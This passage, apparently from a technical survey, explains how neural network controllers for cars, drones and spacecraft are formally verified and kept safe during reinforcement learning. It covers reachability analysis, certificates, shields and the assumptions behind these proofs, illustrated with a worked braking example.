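A program can prove a multi-step property by bounding the network and the dynamics together at each step. The reachable set contains all the states that the closed loop can enter from a given starting set. It is usually impossible to compute exactly, so the program computes an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain it. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) first bounds the actions that the network can choose anywhere in the current set, then bounds the states that the machine can pass through while it holds any one of those actions until the next decision. The states at the end of that interval become the next current set, and the process repeats.

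If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, the controller is safe for the steps covered, because no real run can enter the unsafe set during those steps. If the two sets partly overlap, the result proves neither safety nor a violation, because the overlap may contain only states that the system never reaches. According to the survey, the calculation can prove a violation only when the whole over-approximation lies inside the unsafe set.

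A proof of this kind normally covers a fixed number of steps. According to Kresse and colleagues, it extends to all later steps if one more step leads only to states already in the current set, because the set can then never grow again.

### A proof for the example car

Suppose the car never exceeds 21 m/s, its brakes and the road together provide at least 7.5 m/s² of deceleration, and the controller chooses an action every 0.1 s. The lorry is stationary and the car starts more than 32 m away. When the gap is more than 32 m, the network may do anything that respects the speed limit, and at 32 m or less it brakes fully.

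1. The car covers at most 2.1 m between decisions. When the network first has to brake, the gap is therefore more than 32 − 2.1 = 29.9 m.
2. The car needs at most 29.4 m to stop, so it stops at least 0.5 m short of the lorry.
3. Once the car has stopped, the network keeps braking and the car stays where it is. The reachable set no longer changes, so the proof covers all later time.

The table follows the edge of the reachable set closest to a collision. It compares this policy with one that brakes at 30 m.

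| Time since braking began | Highest speed | Smallest gap, braking at 32 m | Smallest gap, braking at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 21 m/s | 29.9 m | 27.9 m |
| 1 s | 13.5 m/s | 12.65 m | 10.65 m |
| 2 s | 6 m/s | 2.9 m | 0.9 m |
| 2.8 s | 0 m/s | 0.5 m | Collision |

No correct proof can certify the policy that brakes at 30 m, because the run that started at 30.1 m shows that it is dangerous. The overlap with the unsafe set would not show this by itself. If the controller could react instantly, the policy would stop the vehicle 0.6 m short of the lorry, so a proof that left out the delay between decisions would wrongly certify it.

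The argument also depends on a step-wise proof that the trained network brakes fully at every gap up to 32 m and every speed up to 21 m/s. The network that coasts between 17.321 and 17.322 m/s would fail that check.

### Why a safe controller can fail

Over-approximations can produce false alarms, even for the policy that brakes at 32 m. Suppose the verifier starts with a box of states that has gaps from 31 to 33 m and speeds up to 21 m/s. The network brakes in part of the box and may coast in the rest, but a crude verifier would treat both actions as possible everywhere. It would then include a car that coasts from 31 m to 28.9 m at 21 m/s and can no longer stop, although the network would have braked at 31 m. Splitting the box at 32 m removes the false alarm.

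Errors in the computed range can also build up over time. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the car's dynamics multiply a deviation e by 1.1 at each step and the controller subtracts 0.2e, so the deviation shrinks by 10% a step. Suppose e starts between −1 and 1. A program that treats the two appearances of e as unrelated adds a range of ±1.1 to a range of ±0.2 and gets ±1.3 after one step. After ten steps its range is about ±14, while the true range is about ±0.35.

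Whether a proof succeeds can depend on how the designer writes a formula. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example in which stability requires a certain quantity never to be positive. One formula for the quantity gave a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which doesn't rule out positive values. An algebraically equivalent formula gave −5 to 0, which proves the quantity is never positive.

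*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents another approach, CLIPPER, which keeps the connections between time steps by joining the network and the dynamics over all steps into one formula. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the problem into the two cases of a ReLU or divide the range of a state variable at some step. This makes better use of the fact that the same deviation appears in both the dynamics and the correction.

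A designer can also train the controller to be easier to verify. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) included the verifier's bounds in the training objective. They started with a proof over a few steps and gradually lengthened it, while storing states that broke the safety limits or came close. They also trained separate controllers for different starting regions, so each new controller had to cover only the states where earlier ones had failed. On five simulated driving and drone tasks, their proofs covered up to about ten times as many steps as proofs for controllers from earlier methods. The controllers also stayed safe in tests that ran far beyond the verified period, but no proof covers those later steps.

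### Certificates

A certificate is a function of the state that lets a program prove safety over unlimited time without computing the reachable set. The program only has to check how the function's value changes over one time step or at one instant.

A barrier function h divides the state space so that h is positive in a region that contains no unsafe states. For the car, a suitable choice is

h = gap − speed²/15

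This is the distance that would remain after full braking at 7.5 m/s². If h is positive, so is the gap. In continuous time, Li and colleagues give the condition that, for some constant α above zero and wherever h is zero or more,

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

Here α is not the slope that the verifier uses. The condition lets h fall, but lowers the maximum rate as h approaches zero, so h can never become negative. h does not fall while the car brakes at 7.5 m/s² or more. When the car coasts, h falls at the car's speed, at most 21 m/s.

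The policy that brakes at 30 m and coasts at larger gaps satisfies the condition with α = 35, because h is more than 30 − 29.4 = 0.6 m whenever it coasts. The certificate is valid only for a controller that reacts instantly. If the controller decides every 0.1 s, h can fall by 2.1 m before the next decision, from just over 0.6 m to about −1.5 m. If it brakes at 32 m instead, h starts above 2.6 m and is still above 0.5 m after the delay. The designer of a controller that decides at intervals must therefore check h over a whole interval.

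A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state. For a system that moves in steps, it must meet these conditions in a region around the target:

- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(state), for some κ between 0 and 1.
- The system cannot leave the region.

In the lane-keeping example, V can be the size of the deviation. Each step multiplies it by 0.9, so κ is 0.1. If the policy also adds an error of up to 1 cm per step, V may never reach zero. Li and colleagues give a version of the theorem for such disturbances, in which the bound on V is the largest disturbance divided by κ. Here the bound is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 m, so a car that starts within 0.1 m of the centre stays within 0.1 m, which matches the earlier table.

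Proving that the system stays in the region where V is below some level ρ is difficult in practice because verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes, and the region is usually curved. Li and colleagues therefore check every state in a surrounding box and accept it if either V is at least ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. States outside the curved region pass automatically, and from any state inside it V falls, so the system remains inside.

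A certificate may be a neural network. Hu, Liu and Wang train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together, then use a constraint solver to search for any state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. They exclude a small ball around the target from this search because V and its rate of change are so close to zero there that the solver's rounding can produce false alarms. Inside the ball, they prove stability separately using a linear approximation of the dynamics. Li and colleagues describe training that includes the verifier's bounds in the objective. For a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, this produced a controller that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

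Certificates can make larger systems practical to verify. Harapanahalli and colleagues used a contraction certificate, which shows that any two runs of a system approach each other as long as they stay in a suitable region. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, they trained a controller and a verified certificate together in under ten minutes. A mathematical shortcut reduced the number of extreme cases to check from more than 10^30 to 1,024.

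According to the survey, learning a certificate doesn't remove the need for proof, because someone still has to verify the certificate. A certificate can also restrict a controller while it runs.

### What current methods can handle

Step-wise verification is the most mature approach. A standard test is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses small neural networks to choose turns. The survey finds that many verifiers perform about equally well on ACAS Xu but differ more on CartPole, Lunar Lander and Dubin's rejoin, in which an aircraft must join another in formation. As the number of properties grows, bound propagation starts to outperform exact solvers.

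A designer may also want to know every input for which the network acts unsafely, for example to decide where to retrain it. This set is the preimage of the unsafe output, and computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. For VCAS, a network that advises pilots to climb or descend, an exact analysis took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method, PREMAP, covered 90.8% of the same region in 12.8 seconds.

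The survey compares PREMAP with RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method.

| Task | PREMAP | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7% in 656 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

PREMAP's results contained no errors, while RF-ProVe's error was 0.06% on VCAS and 0.3% on the other tasks. Either method can help a designer find the worst parts of a policy, but a map that covers 90% of the unsafe region cannot show that the inputs outside the map are safe.

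All these tests used fully connected ReLU networks of modest size. Policies with memory are harder to verify because their actions depend on the history of a run as well as the current input. Transformers include operations that cannot be split into linear cases. The survey lists verifying both as an open problem.

### Trading certainty for scale

Probabilistic verification bounds the probability of an unsafe action over a range of inputs, often with a stated level of confidence. It can handle larger problems because it doesn't have to prove that the controller is safe on every input.

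The simplest version, which works for a network of any size, draws random inputs and applies the 3/N rule for clean test records. If 3,000 inputs are all safe, the designer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in 1,000 is unsafe. But the band of speeds at which the faulty network coasts is only one part in 20,000 of the range from 0 to 20 m/s, so a sample of 3,000 random speeds has about an 86% chance of missing it. The designer's statement would still be true, because the band is much smaller than one part in 1,000.

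The probability also applies only to the distribution from which the program draws its inputs. If cruise control holds the car at 17.3215 m/s, the fault will cause a crash every time the car approaches a stationary lorry, even if the fault covers only a tiny part of the input range. More advanced methods, such as PT-LiRPA, combine sampling with bound propagation. PT-LiRPA does not have to assume a particular kind of sensor noise, but it still allows a small chance of an unsafe action.

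The same trade-off applies to whole runs, where a program can sample simulated trajectories and put a confidence bound on the chance of a crash.

### Closed-loop competitions

According to the survey, multi-step verification still lacks standard benchmarks, which makes methods hard to compare. The closest thing to a standard is an annual competition in verifying neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four verifiers (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted the same 12 problems as in 2025. The competition does not rank the verifiers, and the organisers warn that the choice of problems may favour some of them.

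The problems are much smaller than real driving or flying. In one, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. The controller has five layers of 20 units and makes a decision every 0.1 s. The verifier must prove that the car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds, or 50 decisions, when its starting speed can vary by only 0.2 m/s. Another problem, VerticalCAS, uses nine networks of 100 ReLUs each to advise a pilot to climb or descend. It is difficult partly because the pilot can respond to the same advice in several ways, and the proof has to cover all of them.

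The verifiers differ in what they prove. Immrax treats each controller as if it reacted continuously, although the benchmarks specify decisions at intervals. A controller can be safe under one timing assumption and unsafe under the other, as the policy that brakes at 30 m shows.

Closed-loop proofs still fail on Docking2D, a competition problem in which a simulated spacecraft must approach a docking point at a safe speed. Kresse and colleagues report that none of the 2025 entries could certify the full starting region. Akinwande and colleagues consider scale the main obstacle, because even the best verifiers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of practical autonomous machines.

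*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a separate contest that tests networks on their own. The contest includes ACAS Xu, and CORA entered it too. A verifier's success there is evidence about single decisions, so it does not show that the verifier can handle a closed loop.

### Repairing a controller that fails verification

When verification fails, a designer can retrain the controller, but retraining may introduce new faults elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO to change only the actions that prevent a proof. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. The verifier can therefore use the exact action in each cell instead of bounding a network's output.

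1. ReachECO computes the reachable set step by step until it finds a possible entry into the unsafe set, or into states it already knows to be lost.
2. It looks for another action at that step that avoids the danger. For each action it tries, every state that could follow must also have a safe way to continue.
3. If it finds none, it goes back one decision and searches again, now looking one step further ahead. It also records any states that it has proved to be lost.
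4. It combines the changes from all the failures. Two of them may require different actions in the same cell, in which case it looks for other solutions or goes further back.
5. It changes the cells and resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes affect. It repeats the process until the proof succeeds or it can find no repair.

With the policy that brakes at 30 m, the car is already braking fully when it collides, so no other action would help at that moment. ReachECO would have to go back more than 20 decisions, to the tick on which the car coasted. With small enough cells, it could then change coasting to braking only at speeds above about 20.5 m/s and gaps between 30 and 31.5 m. Slower cars would still brake at 30 m, whereas moving the braking point to 32 m would affect every car.

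Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks. In one, adaptive cruise control, a car must not hit a vehicle ahead that travels at constant speed. In another, Car2D, a simulated car must steer around two obstacles to reach a goal.

| Task | Controllers certified | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 of 5 | About 13% on average | 19 seconds on average |
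| Docking2D | 3 of 3 | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car2D | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 seconds |

The cruise-control proofs hold for unlimited time and cover about 96% of the states in which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead, is within 100 m of it and can still avoid a collision. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. None of the controllers that the researchers instead retrained with a penalty for unsafe behaviour passed every test run, let alone verification.

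On Docking2D, the researchers used a larger starting region than the competition and followed the spacecraft for more than 850 steps, until it docked. One of their controllers had been safe in only 76% of test runs from that region, but ReachECO made it certifiable by changing fewer than one cell in 100,000. Another had passed every test but still needed changes to five cells before it could be certified.

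The original Car2D controller had also completed 1,000 test runs without a failure, yet the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. The test runs almost never entered some of the cells that ReachECO changed. Those cells may have contained a rare fault that testing missed, or the over-approximation may have included states that the car could not reach. The proof does not show which, but the repaired controller is safe in either case, as long as the model of the car is correct.

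Searching many steps ahead is slow. On a smaller version of the cruise-control task, with gaps of up to 30 m, repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO did not record lost states. Recording them reduced this to 29 seconds, and supplying the exact set of lost states reduced it to 3, but for most machines nobody knows that set. ReachECO is guaranteed to stop eventually, but it may stop without a repair because none exists, its over-approximation is too coarse, or it tried too few actions. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few state variables, and they consider larger ones the most important remaining challenge.

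## Keeping exploration inside verified limits

A proof about a trained network covers one set of weights. Training changes the weights at every update, so verifying each new policy before the machine used it would mean repeating the proof thousands of times. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) report in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* that the best verifiers of the time could not verify a single network from their experiments within half an hour.

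The alternative is to verify actions instead of the network. Krasowski (2024) calls this online verification in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, a program works out which actions are safe in the current state, and a component called a shield restricts the controller to those actions. The network can change as often as training requires because the proof does not depend on it.

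### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shields to reinforcement learning, and Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review what has become of the idea. The standard version works as follows:

1. **Model.** The designer describes the machine and its surroundings as a finite set of states and lists every state that could follow each action. The model needs only the features that matter for safety. For the example car, these are the gap and the speed, but not the destination.
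2. **Specification.** The designer states what must never happen, for example that the gap reaches zero. A specification can also involve time, such as a rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.
3. **Dangerous states.** A program starts with a list of the unsafe states. It adds every state in which, whatever the controller does, the surroundings can respond in a way that leads to a state already on the list. It repeats this until it finds no more. The final list is the model's losing set.
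4. **Safe actions.** An action is safe if none of its possible outcomes is on the list.
5. **Blocking or replacement.** A pre-shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action that the learner has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.
6. **Update.** The learner adjusts its policy using the reward. If a post-shield replaced the action, the program should credit the reward to the action that the machine carried out, or the learner will draw the wrong conclusion about the one it proposed.

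A formula can take the place of the list if the dynamics are simple. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give a verified condition for a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v:

2B · (gap − ε) > v² + (u + B) · (uT² + 2Tv)

Here u is the proposed acceleration, B is the braking that the vehicle can always achieve, T is the longest time between decisions, and ε allows for errors in measuring the gap. If the condition holds, the vehicle can apply u for T seconds and still stop in time by braking fully. With B = 7.5 m/s², T = 0.1 s and no measurement error, a shield for the example car would permit these actions at 20 m/s:

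| Action | Permitted when the gap exceeds |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 29.2 m |
| Coast | 28.7 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 27.6 m |
| Brake fully, at 7.5 m/s² | 26.7 m |

At a gap of 28 m, the car can still explore by comparing the two braking strengths, and neither can cause a crash. If the measured positions of the car and the lorry could each be wrong by 0.25 m, ε would be 0.5 m and every gap in the table would grow by 0.5 m.

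### Why looking ahead is not enough

A simpler shield would check only whether the next state is a collision. If the car coasts towards the lorry at 20 m/s, this shield first intervenes at a gap of 2 m. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the lorry at 19.2 m/s.

Checking further ahead helps, but a lookahead that is long enough at one speed can be too short at a higher one. At 20 m/s, a program that simulates one second of coasting intervenes 20 m from the lorry, and the car hits it at 10 m/s. With a lookahead of 1.5 seconds, the program intervenes at 30 m and the car stops 3.3 m short. At 40 m/s, the 1.5-second lookahead makes the program intervene at 60 m, but the car needs 107 m to stop.

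*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that no fixed lookahead is long enough for every system, much as Kang and colleagues did for planners that check densities. The paper's counterexample is a chain of safe states that leads only to the unsafe set and can be made longer than any fixed lookahead. A shield must therefore keep the machine out of the whole losing set. Two lookahead methods also broke the safety limits in some of the paper's vehicle simulations.

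### Allowing a small risk

Step 3 assumes that the surroundings always behave in the worst possible way for the controller. This gives an absolute guarantee, but it may leave no safe actions. For example, Könighofer and colleagues point out that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically.

For each action, a probabilistic shield instead calculates the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that calculates these probabilities from a model and gives the learner a list of permitted actions at every step.

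The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk over a whole run can exceed it. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a controller makes four decisions, and each time it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of failure. With a threshold of 10%, the shield permits the risky action every time, because the controller could choose the harmless one from then on. A controller that takes the risk all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

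They also tested thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5% on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package past buildings. In each cell of the map, the wind had a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. With a threshold of 0%, the drone took a long detour around the buildings and earned less reward. With 3% or 5%, it flew between them, and compared with an unshielded drone, it stayed slightly farther from the walls, learned faster and earned more reward.

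### Backup controllers and barrier filters

Aerospace engineers often use runtime assurance, which pairs an experimental controller with a trusted backup and switches between them automatically. They have used it for spacecraft docking and for aircraft that taxi with learned components. The switch relies on a recoverable set, a set of safe states that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control. If the experimental controller's action would take the machine out of this set, the backup acts instead, so the machine stays in the set under either controller.

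The size of the set depends on how good the backup is. Suppose the car's backup brakes at only 4 m/s². The car then needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the backup has to take over at a gap of about 52 m. A learned policy that brakes fully at 32 m would also be safe, but the backup would always take over before the gap got that small.

Miller and colleagues tried to recover some of this lost freedom by training the switch itself with reinforcement learning. If rewards are at most r per step and the system has n states, they set the penalty for an unsafe state at

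r / (γⁿ · (1 − γ))

They prove that the best switching policy under this penalty is safe whenever a safe one exists. In experiments, they replaced n with the length of a run. For r = 1, γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500. The trained switch never broke a safety limit in the tests, and it often used the experimental controller over 50% more than the lookahead methods did. But like the earlier theorem on crash penalties, this one covers only the best policy, which training may not have found, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained switch is safe.

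A barrier filter adjusts the learner's action gradually instead of switching. With the barrier function from the previous section, h = gap − speed²/15, the condition on h becomes a limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ 7.5 · (αh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s and α = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 56.7 m | 30 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 46.7 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 36.7 m | 10 m | −3.75 m/s² |
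| 26.7 m | 0 | −7.5 m/s² |

If the learner proposes coasting at 36.7 m, the filter substitutes braking at 3.75 m/s², the nearest permitted action. As before, a filter that acts only every 0.1 s needs an extra margin.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of enforcing verified limits: replacing an unsafe action, substituting the nearest safe one, and offering the learner only safe actions. In tests with five learning algorithms on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, all three kept the machines safe. Replacement performed best on average, although it is comparatively simple to build.

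### Carrying a proof over to the learner

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, start from a computer-checked proof about a machine's equations of motion. For a car following another, they proved that the car avoids a collision if it takes only actions from a certain set, in any order. The proof does not identify the best of these actions, and some, such as always dropping further back, are safe but useless. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, uses reinforcement learning to choose among them.

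A program derives two tests from the proof. The controller monitor checks whether an action belongs to the proved set in the current state. The model monitor checks whether the equations can account for the last change of state. As long as the model monitor finds no discrepancy, the learner chooses only from the proved set. If it finds one, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may try any action, which is why the method is called speculative. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the equations describe the environment accurately, every state the learner reaches is safe, whichever learning algorithm it uses.

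They trained a simulated car for 100,000 steps, with and without the method, and then ran each policy from 12,848 starting states.

| Outcome | Justified Speculative Control | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

The shielded policy never crashed, but it lost the car ahead in 96% of runs. In a second experiment, the simulator had a 5% chance of changing the distance between the cars by 2 units. The equations did not allow for this change, so the theorem no longer ruled out crashes. The shielded policy crashed from 5 starting states and the ordinary policy from 10,561.

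Hunt and colleagues extended the approach to controllers that learn from images. A separate network locates the obstacles, and a monitor uses their positions to check each action. The controllers had no safety violations on four simulated tasks, while an unshielded learner took many unsafe actions. Their safety proof assumes that the measured positions are never wrong by more than a fixed distance, and they acknowledge that no method exists for verifying this. They also prove that the best policy under the shield is the best among the policies the monitor accepts. It may not be the best safe policy, because a verifier may reject safe actions, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues explain.

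### Improving the shield during training

A fixed shield may restrict the learner more than necessary. REVEL, a method from Anderson and colleagues, improves the shield as the learner improves. It combines a neural network with a simpler controller that a program can verify. Each proof comes with an invariant, a set of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. The simple controller always keeps the machine inside this set. The machine carries out the network's action if every state that could follow is in the invariant. Otherwise the simple controller acts.

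1. The designer supplies a first simple controller and a proof that it is safe.
2. REVEL trains a network to imitate the simple controller.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the network. The proof remains valid because it concerns only the simple controller and its invariant.
4. REVEL searches for a new simple controller that imitates the improved network as closely as possible and still passes verification. It then returns to step 2.

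The simple controller applies a different linear rule in each region of the state space, which makes it much easier to verify than a neural network.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated tasks, including cruise control, driving around obstacles and balancing a pendulum. They compared it with DDPG, a standard algorithm, which they penalised for safety violations, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to limit violations on average. Both baselines violated the safety limits on eight of the ten. The table gives the average number of violations per training run on five tasks.

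| Task | DDPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 |
| Mountain car | 0 | 4 |

REVEL's proof rules out safety violations on all ten tasks, provided the real dynamics stay within the bounds the researchers wrote by hand for each task. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks. It also beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four tasks, including two by a wide margin. In cruise control, the fixed shield made the car slow down early, while REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing. The comparison with DDPG and CPO is not quite even because REVEL started with a safe controller and a model of the dynamics, which they lacked.

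### Verifying against a learned model

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu remove the need for a hand-written model. Their method, VELM, records how the machine moves and searches for a formula, built from arithmetic, sines and cosines, that fits the data. It then adds an error band wide enough to cover every recorded step. If the formula for the car predicted that full braking cuts its speed by 0.80 m/s per tick, and the recorded values ranged from 0.77 to 0.82, the band would be ±0.03 m/s.

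VELM trains a network inside this model. It also trains a simpler controller, with a separate linear rule for each time step, to imitate the network, and verifies that this controller is safe by computing its reachable set. On the real machine, the network may act only if every predicted next state lies in the verified set. Otherwise the simpler controller takes over. After each run, VELM fits a new formula if any step in the new data fell outside the band.

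VELM's guarantee is weaker than REVEL's. If the real next state falls outside the band with probability less than δ, the machine is safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^t. For δ = 1/10,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 90%. Nobody knows δ exactly, because VELM sets the band from steps already taken. The first controller has no guarantee, since it must collect data before there is a model to verify against.

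Wang and Zhu also used ten simulated tasks to compare VELM with SAC, which ignores safety, and with two methods that learn neural models. One of these, SPICE, also has a shield, but the shield uses a linear approximation of the learned model and looks only about five steps ahead. All of VELM's controllers except the first had almost no violations, and VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. It earned about as much reward as SAC on nine of the ten tasks.

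| Task | Share of steps on which VELM's shield intervened | Share for SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |
| Cruise control | 23% | 78% |
| CartPole | 12% | 81% |
| LALO20, a molecular network | 49% | 79% |

VELM's reward fell short of SAC's only on LALO20, where its shield intervened most often. The remaining violations are compatible with the proof, which concerns the learned formula, but they show that a controller verified as safe in a learned model can still fail on the machine. Even if the tests had found no violations, they would not have proved the controller safe on the machine.

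Other methods that learn their shields face the same difficulty. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of future safety costs, and its guarantee includes the error in that estimate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps rebuilding the shield from new data. To gather that data, the controller may have to try actions the current shield forbids, which brings back the danger the shield was meant to remove.

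| Design | What the designer must supply | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete shield | A finite model covering everything the system can do, or its probabilities | No violations, or a limit on the risk that remains after each action |
| Justified Speculative Control | Equations of motion and a proof about a set of actions | No violations while the equations hold |
| REVEL | Worst-case bounds on the dynamics and a first verified controller | No violations by any policy during training, within the bounds |
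| VELM | The kinds of function the formula may contain, and a first run without a shield | A probability of safety that falls with each step |

### The price of a shield

Shields often speed up learning, because the learner spends no time in unsafe states. In another test by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to avoid a second drone that the shield treated as hostile. The shielded learner never collided and needed a fraction of the training time. But Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can slow learning by keeping the learner out of states that would have helped it learn the task.

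A cautious shield may leave the learner few actions to choose from. Krasowski gives the example of a car at a city junction where the program can verify only one action, standing still. Avoiding this requires a tighter specification or a more precise model, and both take work.

Shields can also require a lot of computation. On one of REVEL's road tasks, updating the shield took about seven hours, while training the network took 16 minutes. VELM spent only about 28% of its time on the shield. Könighofer and colleagues report that discrete shields can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

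Sometimes no safe action exists. If the example car is travelling at 20 m/s and a vehicle pulls out and stops 20 m ahead, full braking only slows the car to 10 m/s before it hits. The designer must provide a fallback for these cases, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action, but the fallback does not guarantee safety. Designers can also weaken the specification so that unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count as violations, but then the proof may hold even though the car crashes.

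Finally, a learner can come to depend on its shield. Suppose the shield always brakes when the learner proposes coasting at 27 m, and the program credits the reward to braking. The learner never receives evidence that coasting there is bad, so the network's value for it comes from extrapolation and may be far too high. VELM's cruise-control network would have crashed into the car ahead without its shield. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues found that a small penalty each time the shield intervened improved training. The penalty also discourages unsafe proposals, but it does not prove that the network has stopped making them, so the shield has to stay in place after training unless someone verifies the network on its own.

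## Where the proofs depend on assumptions, and the alternatives

The proof that the example car never hits the lorry assumes, among other things, that the brakes and the road together provide at least 7.5 m/s² of deceleration. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs up to 55 m to stop, but it may start braking when the gap is as small as 29.9 m. In the worst case it hits the lorry at 14 m/s. The proof is still valid, and a proof-checking program would still accept it, but it doesn't apply to the wet road because the assumption about deceleration is false there.

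Distributional shift can therefore undermine a proof much as it undermines a trained policy, by changing a condition that had stayed fixed. A proof has the advantage that its assumptions are written down, so an engineer can check the figure of 7.5 m/s² against measurements of the road. Nobody can tell which road conditions a network depends on by looking at its weights.

### Premises that can fail

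Small errors in the dynamics can cause a collision. The certified car stops as little as 0.5 m short of the lorry, so it can collide if the braking is 7.3 m/s² instead of 7.5. The dynamics also include the computer. If it takes 0.2 s to make a decision instead of 0.1 s, the car travels another 2.1 m before it brakes and can hit the lorry at about 5 m/s, even with the full 7.5 m/s² of braking.

The proof also assumes that the controller knows the gap. A designer can add a margin for measurement error, as in the shield's formula, if they know the largest possible error. That is reasonable for a laser rangefinder, but a network that finds obstacles in camera images may miss the lorry altogether.

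To rule out a missed lorry, the designer would have to prove that the network finds the lorry in every image that contains one. Nobody has a formula that separates those images from all others, so there is no precise property to prove. A verifier can show that slightly changing the pixels of one photograph does not change the network's answer, but fog or a different angle changes the pixels far more. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) observes that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data.

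Even a precise specification can be incomplete. A car can obey a rule against hitting a lorry by staying parked forever, or by braking fully with another car ten metres behind it. The Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge hit nothing, but two other vehicles then crashed. Its stop would have counted as safe under a specification that forbade only its own collisions.

Designers can add requirements. For example, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), describes "reach-while-avoid" tasks, in which a vehicle must reach a target while avoiding obstacles. A car that stays parked would fail this requirement. But somebody still has to think of each hazard, and no proof can show that the list is complete.

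### Keeping several models at once

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, call proofs about a single well-modelled environment "necessary but not sufficient" for safe reinforcement learning. Because a model's dynamics may be wrong, they start with several models, each with its own proof.

1. Before the controller goes into use, a program produces variants of an initial model. It might add an unknown factor to the braking, or turn a stationary obstacle into a moving one. It changes the control rule and the proof to match.
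2. At each step, the controller may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model.
3. The program compares the result with each model and discards those that cannot account for it.
4. In an extended version, the controller sometimes chooses a safe action because its result will rule out a model.

Suppose the example car has three models of the road, in which full braking decelerates it at 8, 4 or 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, it must initially allow for the weakest braking and stay at least 100 m from the lorry. If it brakes fully for one tick while it is still more than 100 m away, its speed drops by 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2 m/s. A drop of 0.8 m/s rules out the two slippery roads, and the car can then wait until it is about 25 m from the lorry before braking again.

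Fulton and Platzer prove that if one of the models is accurate, the program never discards it and every state the controller reaches is safe. The program eventually discards the wrong models if the controller always has a safe action that would expose them. The braking example in Saligrama's work relied on this kind of safe, repeatable test.

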